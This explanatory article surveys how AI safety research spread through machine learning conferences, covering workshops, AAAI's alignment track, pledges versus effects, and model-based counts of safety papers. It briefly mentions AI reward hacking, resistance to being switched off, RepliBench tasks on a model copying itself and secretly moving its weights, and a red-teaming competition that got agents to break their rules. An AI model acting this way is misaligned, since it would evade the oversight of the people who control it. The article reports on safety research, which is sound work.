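# AI safety at machine learning conferences and in leaders' public statements

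## What counts as attention to AI safety, and what counts as work on it?

AI safety is a field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. It draws on computer science, engineering and philosophy. Since about 2015 it has gone from a marginal topic in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, to one discussed at the field's main conferences and in speeches by company heads and ministers. People use the name for different things, so any count of safety papers depends on which meaning the counter uses.

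In the narrow sense, AI safety is research on keeping highly capable AI systems from acting against their makers' intentions or escaping control, and on stopping people from misusing them for catastrophic harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this research to philosophers who feared that an AI more capable than people could lead to human extinction. In a typical paper, researchers might examine whether a language model, a program that learns from text and answers in text, behaves better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Much of the narrow field concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Another large part is interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

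The broad sense adds the reliability, robustness, fairness, privacy and explanation of any AI system. A paper on how much an image classifier's accuracy falls when photographs are blurry counts as AI safety only in this sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend the broad usage in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which reviews the literature up to November 2023. They gathered 2,783 mostly peer-reviewed papers, kept 383 after screening and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noisy data and outliers, and the smallest concerned "undesirable behavior", which includes AI agents resisting correction. Their method somewhat favors that result, because "robust" was one of their three safety search terms and they left out the online forums where, as they acknowledge, certain communities do much of their discussion of AI safety. Still, the review is strong evidence that not everyone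 who works on AI safety is working on extinction risk.

AI ethics is research on harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. An example would be a paper on whether a credit-scoring model rejects women more often than men with the same repayment record. According to Roytburg and Miller, narrow-sense safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective where ethics researchers tend to see a system that reproduces old inequities on a larger scale. Some on the ethics side object that talk of future catastrophe draws money and talent away from work on harms that are already happening. Some engineers answer that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes in how a model is trained.

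AI safety and AI ethics overlap. Fairness belongs both to AI ethics and to AI safety in the broad sense, and ethics researchers who write about "transparency" often want much the same thing as safety researchers who write about interpretability. Even so, researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. In Roytburg and Miller's sample of conference papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field.

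### How a machine learning conference works

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, whereas researchers in many other sciences rely on journals. The four that matter most for AI safety are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They have become very big, and in 2026 ICML alone received 24,661 papers and accepted 6,552, according to Kommersant's *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from the meeting in Seoul.

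The main track carries most of the prestige, and its papers make up a conference's principal proceedings. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors submit anonymous papers of up to nine pages. Other researchers, also anonymous, write reviews, and the authors may respond but may not revise the paper at that stage. The reviewers then confer with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers and makes the initial decision with a senior area chair. NeurIPS publishes the reviews alongside accepted papers, and it can revoke an acceptance if nobody presents the work.

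NeurIPS reviewers judge papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality (NeurIPS, 2026). None of these criteria requires a result to make any AI system less dangerous. A safety paper has to meet the same standards of soundness and novelty as a paper on faster training. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics, from computer vision to neuroscience. Safety is not among them, though the list is open-ended and "socio-technical aspects of AI" comes close. Authors submit safety papers under other topics, so anyone counting them has to sort through titles, abstracts or keywords.

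A special track is a part of a conference with its own call for papers and review criteria for one theme. AAAI has one on AI alignment. AAAI (2026) asks reviewers for that track whether a paper addresses a central problem of safe and aligned AI, and whether its authors know the earlier work. Topics for the next conference, in February 2027, include the oversight of AI systems that themselves do AI research. Authors have to choose between the main track and the alignment track when they submit, because AAAI does not transfer papers between them. The track's papers are full publications, and AAAI (2025) put that year's alignment papers in their own issue of the proceedings.

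Position papers argue for a view about what people in the field should do. NeurIPS (2026) reviews them for novelty, rigour and significance and publishes them in the proceedings. It accepts arguments and literature syntheses as support, whereas other tracks generally expect completed technical advances. A safety position paper can therefore be serious scholarship without including an experiment.

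*NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops as informal venues for work in progress, with seven to nine hours of sessions each. The conference chooses the workshops, and the organisers of each one usually issue their own call for papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals this year, and its chairs also tried to balance research areas. A new safety workshop is therefore good evidence that some researchers wanted to meet and that the chairs thought the subject deserved a place, but it is weaker evidence of finished research. Most workshop papers are not published in formal proceedings, so the same study can appear at a workshop one year and on the main track the next, and a careless count will include it twice.

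Acceptance matters to researchers because places are scarce and colleagues see them as a mark of quality. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Institutions advertise their totals. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, announced its 94 main-track and 16 workshop papers two days before NeurIPS 2026 opened on 6 December. FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*, an article in the French trade press, compares the big technology groups' interest in the conference to the interest they would take in an industrial summit.

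*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that more newcomers to natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, are publishing their first papers in the field mostly at general machine learning conferences. Their share rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024. The paper also cites earlier findings that authors seek status and reputation when they choose where to publish. If that holds for safety researchers, a conference that opens a safety track gives doctoral students a career reason to work on safety.

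Conference acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of them. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance, though by less than an outsider might expect. In a similar trial in 2014, the disagreement rate was 25.9%. *Position* (2025), a position paper that calls for a conference track for refutations, lists well-known work that reviewers initially rejected. This includes the best paper of ICLR 2025, which NeurIPS had rejected the year before, though its key contributions hardly changed in between. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a piece of safety research. Totals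 over thousands of papers are more reliable because much of the noise cancels out.

### Warnings, aims, pledges and binding rules

Public statements about AI safety need sorting, as papers do. In a warning, a speaker describes a danger, such as that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon, but doesn't commit to doing anything about it. An aim is an outcome the speaker would like to see, such as AI that benefits everyone. A pledge is a promise to do something or to refrain from it. Most company pledges on AI are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces and that the company can usually withdraw or rewrite. A binding rule is one that a court or regulator can enforce even if the company objects.

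One speech can contain all of these, and listeners can easily mistake a stated aim for a pledge. For example, "We will always put safety first" is worded as a promise, but it is too vague for anyone to tell which act would break it.

Outsiders can hold someone to a pledge if it specifies who is bound, what they must do, by when, who will check, and what happens if they break it. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, announced, "The industry has a duty to make AI safe, and we are committed to playing our part." Outsiders could not hold Larkfield to that pledge. They could if it instead announced, "From 1 March 2027 Larkfield will release no new model until the Orme Institute has had 30 days of full access to it and has published its findings. If we break this promise, we will withdraw the model within a week."

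| Test | The vague pledge | The precise pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | "The industry", and Larkfield for an undefined part | Larkfield |
| To what act? | None that anyone could observe | No release before 30 days of outside testing and a published report |
| By when? | No date | From 1 March 2027 |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The Orme Institute, and anyone who can compare the dates of report and release |
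| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Withdrawal within a week, though no court could order it |

The vague pledge has a little value, because an employee can quote it in an argument with a manager and a journalist can quote it after an accident. But no one can ever show that Larkfield has broken it. Outsiders can check the precise pledge, although its last clause depends on Larkfield's goodwill unless the company also signs a contract with the institute or a legislature turns the promise into law.

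A pledge can score well on the five tests and still be a poor one. A company may make an exact promise, with a deadline, to do something it was going to do anyway. It may also keep an exact promise that does little for safety. For example, 30 days of testing will miss dangerous behaviour that takes three months to find.

### From attention to effect

People who say that the world is taking AI safety seriously can easily confuse attention, promises, activity and effects, each of which can lead to the next. A chief executive's speech about catastrophe and a crowded workshop both count as attention. A pledge to test models is a promise. Activity begins when somebody spends money or computing power, hires staff or runs the tests. That activity has an effect only if it makes AI systems less likely to do harm than they would otherwise have been.

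Conference papers belong to two stages of this chain. A rise in their number is evidence of attention, since it shows that authors and reviewers find the subject worth their time. Each paper also counts as activity because it is a piece of research. Peer review was not designed to establish effect, which depends on whether the method works outside the paper's own experiments and whether any developer uses it. The chain can also start with activity, since many academics do safety research without anyone having promised anything.

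Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can break. Organisation theorists call such breaks decoupling and have studied them for decades. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviews that research and distinguishes two forms of decoupling.

In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation declares a policy but does not carry it out, which breaks the chain between promise and activity. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call this the "classic" notion of decoupling. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars in the United States as clean until the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the company had installed software that ran the emission controls fully only during official tests.

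That case was deliberate, but many others are less clear. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was not always intentional. A broken AI pledge is therefore evidence of such a gap, but it doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive.

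Means–ends decoupling is harder to spot. The organisation does what it said it would do, but the practice fails to serve its aim. For example, auditors had inspected garment factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh against a code on working conditions before it collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. They carried out the inspections as promised, but did not check whether the building was structurally sound.

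Pressure for transparency helps mainly with gaps between policy and practice. Journalists and regulators can ask whether a company ran its audit, and a company that expects to be asked has reason to run one. Finding out whether the audit did any good takes a different kind of inquiry. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, similarly argues that researchers need to move from studying whether companies carry out such programmes to studying how the programmes affect the environment and society.

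Means–ends decoupling is more likely where outsiders cannot easily see what an organisation does, trace causes or measure results. All three are difficult for AI safety in the narrow sense, and measuring results may be the hardest. A factory inspector can count injuries before and after a new rule, but the catastrophes that narrow-sense researchers want to prevent have not happened, so no accident rate would fall if their work succeeded. Evidence of effect has to come from less direct signs, such as whether a safeguard survives a determined attack or whether developers build it into the systems they sell.

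## How did AI safety enter the machine learning conferences?

AI safety entered the machine learning conferences mainly through workshops, which a few researchers can propose without changing the main track. AAAI hosted workshops on AI and ethics in 2015 and 2016. The *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* followed in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, with talks on teaching ethics to AI practitioners and on "AI rebellion".

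### The first safety workshops

ICML hosted an early safety workshop, called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has performed well will continue to do so on new inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. This is AI safety in the broad sense, so an engineer did not need to be interested in human extinction to submit a paper.

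In the same month Steinhardt and five co-authors published a research agenda for the field. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Dario Amodei, the first author, was then at Google and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper sets out five problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

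- The robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (a side effect).
- It covers up a mess so that its sensors no longer detect any dirt, and collects its reward (reward hacking).
- Its owner has too little time to check most of what it does (scalable supervision).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket while it is still learning (unsafe exploration).
- It carries habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

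Researchers could study all five with the methods and small test environments they already had, which made the subject easier to bring to a machine learning conference than a philosophical argument about extinction.

Steinhardt announced another edition of the workshop for 9 December 2016 at NeurIPS (then abbreviated NIPS) in Barcelona. According to NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers also wanted techniques for deploying autonomous systems at a scale where people can no longer monitor them. That goal is closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. The workshop had 29 papers, and its sponsors included CSER, a centre at the University of Cambridge that studies risks of human extinction. CSER said it backed such workshops because they embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with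 the same risks, reported that two other events at the conference dealt with near-term safety, while Steinhardt's workshop also covered long-term problems.

The workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* returned to ICML in 2017. It divided its subject into robustness, recognizing when conditions have changed, and adapting to new ones. On 9 December that year, NeurIPS hosted the workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, for which Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues compared AI agents to people whose incentives differ from those of the people they work for. They pointed out that AI agents quite often "hack" the reward function their designers give them.

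The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), one attendee's account of that year's conference, describes near-term AI safety as already mainstream and long-term safety as slowly becoming so. This was a general impression from an organisation that wanted the subject to grow, but it fits the workshop titles, which had moved from reliability to alignment within eighteen months.

### SafeAI at AAAI

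AAAI's main safety workshop, SafeAI, started in 2019 and, unlike most workshops, published formal proceedings. The first volume, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019), had editors from three universities, a French research institute and Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. There were 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). A team from IBM won the best paper prize for a method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

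The workshop had grown only a little by its fifth edition, held in Washington in February 2023. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the committee accepted 17 of 48 submissions as full papers and 11 as posters. The committee included engineers from Airbus, BMW, Renault and Huawei. Most of the sessions dealt with robustness, verification and uncertainty, and a speaker from Siemens talked about driverless regional trains. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took part in a panel on alignment and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Far more of the workshop's papers addressed the safety of systems such as train control than the risks of superhuman AI.

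### From impact statements to existential risk

In 2020 NeurIPS required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, good and bad. This reached even authors who didn't attend workshops. The next year NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. Most of the questions concern matters such as reproducibility and data, but in one, authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. They may answer "no" and give a reason.

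These rules made thousands of researchers think, at least briefly, about the consequences of their work. However, an author could satisfy them with a short paragraph written on the day of the deadline, and the rules did not require anyone to do safety research. They also covered any harm to society, so they are as much a part of the history of AI ethics as of AI safety.

The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop addressed catastrophe much more directly. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They invited papers on robustness, monitoring (including interpretability), alignment and "systemic safety", such as using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

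They also offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. To qualify for the second half, authors had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it. The offer suggests that the organisers expected plenty of good papers on robustness but few authors who would mention extinction in print unprompted. Some of the resulting discussions may have expressed sincere views that researchers had kept to themselves, and others may have been written for the money, but the papers alone would not show which were which.

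Conferences also began to include safety in the subject areas for submitted papers. By 2025, ICLR had an area that grouped alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and societal considerations, and ICML listed safety under trustworthy machine learning. Conferences use these areas to match papers with reviewers, so a safety paper has a better chance of reaching someone who knows the earlier work. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS did the same in 2025.

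Safety workshops meanwhile became more specialised. In 2025 ICLR hosted one on alignment between people and AI, ICML one on the technical side of AI governance, and NeurIPS one on mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its network. In 2016 a single workshop on reliability had covered most of these topics. Safety workshops multiplied partly because workshops of every kind did. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* lists fifteen, including SafeAI. In 2025 AAAI had 49, including one on AI governance, morality and law. NeurIPS has more than twice that number in 2026, so it is less of a distinction for a safety workshop to be on the programme than it was ten years ago.

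### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI went further than the other large conferences by giving safety a special track. According to AAAI, this was one of three technical tracks in 2023, alongside the main track and one on AI for social impact. The safety track's name and scope have since changed.

| Conference | Name of the track | Topics new to the call |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, February 2023 | Safe and Robust AI | Safe learning and control, uncertainty, formal verification, detection of anomalies |
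| Vancouver, February 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | Fairness, explanation, and faults of generative AI such as hallucination and toxicity |
| Philadelphia, February to March 2025 | AI Alignment | Human values and preferences, oversight of highly capable systems, superintelligence, governance |
| Singapore, January 2026 | AI Alignment | None |
| Montréal, February 2027 | AI Alignment | Recursive self-improvement, groups of AI systems, manipulation and emotional reliance |

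AAAI's special track on safe and robust AI began as an engineering one. Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* warned of "catastrophic failures" by AI systems that cannot cope with uncertainty in areas such as robotics, medicine and the economy. The chairs worked at two American universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For 2024, AAAI kept most of the call's text and added responsible AI, citing the surge of interest in generative AI.

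In its call for 2025, AAAI made a different kind of argument, that as people build more capable systems, it becomes crucial that the systems' goals and actions match human values. One of the eight topics was superintelligence, which covered how to control and monitor systems that may surpass people in some respects. Two of the five chairs worked at Anthropic, and a third was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has become one of the best-known people warning about AI. A clause on submission limits still used the 2024 track's abbreviation, which suggests that the organisers had adapted that track and overlooked the clause.

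Much of this history depended on a fairly small number of people who kept making proposals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, helped organise the NeurIPS workshops of 2016 and 2017 and has been a chair of the alignment track every year. All three of the track's chairs for 2026 came from universities.

AAAI's stated goal for the track is to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". AAAI (2025) describes the review criteria as slightly different from those of the main track. Reviewers consider relevance to alignment, knowledge of earlier work, and novelty, which can come from a new analysis as well as a new method. They also judge whether the authors have tested their approach well enough to prove that it helps people achieve or understand alignment. A clever method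 with no bearing on alignment should therefore be rejected from this track, even if the main track would have accepted it.

For 2027 AAAI added a criterion that credits careful measurements, datasets, benchmarks and tools that other researchers can build on. It also increased the number of keywords authors can choose from, from 12 to 22. The new ones include the monitoring of AI systems, attacks on AI agents and the validity of evaluations, and "recursive self-improvement" replaced "superintelligence". The alignment track's review procedure seems to have changed too, because its 2026 timetable had a date for early rejections and its 2027 timetable has none. In the main track, according to AAAI, some papers are rejected early, after two human reviews and one AI-generated review that doesn't count toward the decision.

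The track grew by 61% in one year. The table of contents of the 2025 volume (AAAI, 2025) lists 66 alignment papers, which fill 586 pages, and *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 106 for 2026. For the 2027 track, AAAI scheduled final decisions for 30 November 2026, ahead of the conference in February.

Many of the papers are about safety in the narrow sense. "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (2025) analyses when an AI assistant would let a person switch it off if the two have different information. A 2026 paper examines confirmation bias as an obstacle to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people struggle to check. Other papers concern longstanding reliability problems, such as proving that a neural network's output stays within set bounds.

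A few titles are hard to connect with either. The 2025 volume includes a paper on classroom questions written with the help of AI, and the 2026 volume includes papers on Chinese essay writing, how models perceive colour and the diagnosis of melanoma. The full papers may contain a case for relevance that their titles do not show. The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. In a 2026 paper on three-dimensional shapes it refers to how well a measure of realism matches the shapes, and in a 2025 paper it refers to matching text with other kinds of data. Counting every paper in the track as alignment research will therefore include some that have little to do with the goals of AI systems.

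### Meetings outside the large conferences

Researchers have also set up their own conferences. The oldest, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), grew out of AI ethics. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, started it in 2018. Its second edition met alongside the AAAI conference in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January 2019 and overlapped with the first SafeAI workshop there. Topics in the AIES (2026) call include worker surveillance, the environmental costs of AI, and "critique, resistance, and refusal".

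The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which also began in 2018, attracts lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that began in 2023, is more technical, and most of its participants work on attacks, defences and privacy. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose name includes both safety and ethics, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

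People come to The Curve, in Berkeley, to talk to each other rather than to present papers. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists, along with a few science fiction writers. He guessed that the median age of the company staff and researchers was about 30. One panel discussed how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement. Much of the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Executives can therefore speak more frankly than on a public stage, but outsiders cannot hold them to what they say.

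Government institutes now regularly take part in machine learning conferences. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models, took ten papers to NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. It also planned a full-day workshop on evaluation, a panel on AI agent safety with the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, and a stand in the exhibition hall, according to its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

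Some of the work would have been difficult for a university group to do alone. With the company Gray Swan AI, the institute ran a competition in which 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. RepliBench has 65 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself, for example by obtaining money or computing power and secretly transferring out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a paper with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the institute found that filtering harmful material out of training data can be ten times more effective against later tampering than defences added after training.

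UK AISI works with developers to improve the safeguards it tests, an advantage few academic authors have. By the time its staff describe a weakness in a conference paper, the company that can fix it may already know about it. The institute also contributed to a review of 445 tests for language models, which found that popular ones often fail to measure what they are meant to. This matters for safety research in general because many papers rely on these tests as evidence that a method works.

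### What a special track changes

When a conference has a separate safety track, the organisers recruit reviewers and area chairs for the subject, and safety papers need not compete for attention with work on faster training. This recruitment also gives more researchers a formal role in the field. Lancaster University's staff record *Fourty-Seventh AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)* (the conference was actually the fortieth) lists service as an area chair for the alignment track among a researcher's professional activities. Universities consider such service when they appoint and promote people.

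A track may have less influence on what researchers study, because it can attract work they would have done anyway. Some researchers in the 2025 alignment track had presented similar work at SafeAI two years before. Matthias König and Holger Hoos had a paper there on verifying that small changes to an input do not alter a neural network's answer, and their 2025 paper, with a third author, was also on verifying neural networks. In both years, Soumyendu Sarkar and several of the same colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to attack AI models, and Saaduddin Mahmud and Shlomo Zilberstein worked on how machines can learn what people want. All of them had chosen their subjects before AAAI had an alignment track, and they could probably have published the later papers elsewhere.

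These groups account for three of the 66 papers, so they show that continuity happens but not how common it is. Other authors may have turned to alignment because the track existed. Authors can also easily relabel existing work. For 2027, AAAI let authors withdraw a paper they had already submitted to the main track and resubmit it to the alignment track. Reviewers still had to agree that the paper was relevant, but its authors did not have to do any new research. The number of papers called alignment research can therefore rise faster than the amount of alignment research when a track opens or grows.

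## How large a share of conference papers is about safety?

In 2025, about one in sixteen papers accepted at the leading machine learning conferences was about AI safety in the narrow sense, up from about one in 300 in 2019. These figures come from two counts published in 2026, both of which used a language model to classify each paper's main topic from its title and abstract.

The smaller count is a public dataset of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Its compilers wanted an overview to help people decide which safety research to prioritise. They found 2,328 safety papers, three quarters of them from 2025 and 2026. Silva (2026) made the larger count, in *Whose Safety?*, with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. It covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the same three, AAAI, three on natural language processing, and three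 on ethics and society. Silva mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and the paper is sharply critical of the field.

| Year | Accepted papers, three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Accepted papers, ten conferences (Silva) | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
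| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 8,302 | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together | 0.7% over both years |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8,633 | as above | as above |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

The 2026 row does not include NeurIPS, which has not met yet. Adding it will greatly increase the number of safety papers but may hardly change their share of all papers, because that share has been similar at the three conferences so far.

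### Why the share matters more than the number

Machine learning conferences have grown so fast that most topics have more papers than they used to. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted papers at five leading AI conferences and found 1,206 in 2014, when one of the five did not meet, and 12,026 in 2024. A topic whose share of papers stayed the same would have had about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014.

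Dividing by the total number of accepted papers corrects for the conferences' growth. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety papers increased from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, a 111-fold rise. All accepted papers increased from 2,701 to 11,979, a 4.4-fold rise, so the share of safety papers grew about 25-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. The other 960 or so reflect a change in what researchers write about, how they describe it, or what reviewers accept.

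The number of papers alone can be misleading. Silva found 318 AI ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, nearly four times as many. But the ten conferences had almost tripled in size, so the share of ethics papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%.

The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small errors because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model had failed to identify nine more that year, the growth would be about 12-fold. Growth since 2020 is also about 12-fold. The shares for recent years are based on hundreds of papers, so a few mistakes hardly change them.

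The number of papers is still the right measure for some purposes. A developer looking for a method to use benefits more from 999 papers than from nine, however many other papers the conferences accepted. Neither figure measures the size of the whole safety field, because both leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. They are better evidence of how far safety has become part of ordinary machine learning research.

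### How the model sorted the papers

Silva used a model because keywords are a poor guide: "bias", like "alignment", has more than one meaning. The procedure had four steps:

1. Silva collected titles and abstracts of main-track papers, mostly from the official proceedings. This left out workshops, demonstrations, and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Silva also dropped 54 papers that had no usable abstract.
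2. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes according to its main focus: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers and 5,202 candidate ethics papers.
3. A variant of the same model reread these candidates with a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) through 2 (one of several equal goals) to 3 (the primary goal).
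4. Silva removed every paper that scored 1. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

The first screening was designed to catch as many safety papers as possible, even if some others got in. The model had instructions to choose safety or ethics in doubtful cases, because the second reading could remove papers kept by mistake but did not cover papers the screening had dropped. Using the long prompt only on the candidates also cut the cost by about 81%. The second reading could not move a paper from one class to another. If the model noted that a "safety" paper belonged under ethics, Silva recorded the note but did not change the class.

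The three-conference count used an earlier DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes. The model also scored each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how directly it addresses safety. The count was published with the prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so an author who disagrees with a label can see why the model chose it.

Both counts depend on how authors describe their work. A model given only the abstract can miss a paper whose safety experiment is described only in the main text. It may also count a paper because the abstract begins with a warning about powerful AI, although the centrality score should identify some of those. Relabelling existing work as safety research can raise the share too.

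### How reliable the labels are

Silva checked the labels by giving a second model, Gemma 4, from a different developer, a sample of 400 papers for the first screening and 454 for the second reading. With the samples weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics. They agreed on 85% about whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to stay in.

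Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two raters who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first screening, each model dropped about 88% of the papers. Two raters dropping papers at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time. The models agreed 98% of the time, about nine tenths of the way from 78% to 100%, and Silva reports a kappa of 0.89.

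For the test of centrality, kappa was only 0.46, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa was low partly because 77% of candidates passed. When one label is that common, two careless raters will agree most of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. The two models also agreed on 85% of papers about whether the abstract mentions harm to people or social groups, but kappa there was 0.70. About half the papers mention such harm, so chance agreement was only around 50%, compared with around 72% for centrality.

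Silva therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays stable when one label is much more common. It was 0.79 for centrality. The published figures also imply that the disagreement went mainly one way. With 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.46, Gemma must have passed roughly 90% of the candidates. A count of safety papers based on Gemma's labels would probably have been higher.

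One of the paper's two authors then read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed. On centrality, this reviewer agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter count. On the first screening, the reviewer agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the original model had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped, which is consistent with the screen's design to err toward keeping papers.

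These checks are useful but cannot catch every error. The only reviewer had helped design the study and looked only at disagreements, so a mistake that both models made would go unnoticed. The two counts are also not independent. They use similar models and definitions, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva's papers, so it is unsurprising that they nearly agree on 2025, at 6.1% and 6.4%.

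The choice of cutoff affects the growth rate more than the rise in percentage points. Silva reports that the share of safety papers was about 1.5 to 2 points lower each year after the second reading than before it, and argues that the loose first screen did not create the trend. That is right about the rise in points, which was around six between 2020 and 2025 on either measure. But the stricter share grew 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the looser one must have grown only fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%. The rise in points is therefore a safer summary than any multiple.

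### When the share jumped

The share of safety papers changed most between 2023 and 2024, rising from 1.5% to 4.2% at the three conferences and from 1.5% to 4.0% at Silva's ten. The total number of accepted papers grew by about 35% in both collections, while the number of safety papers more than tripled. Researchers submit papers roughly half a year before these conferences, so most of the research behind the increase dates from 2023 and early 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

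The share of safety papers at the three conferences rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026, after rising by little more than one point in total over the four years before 2024. This looks like a steady climb that began in 2024, with no sign yet of levelling off.

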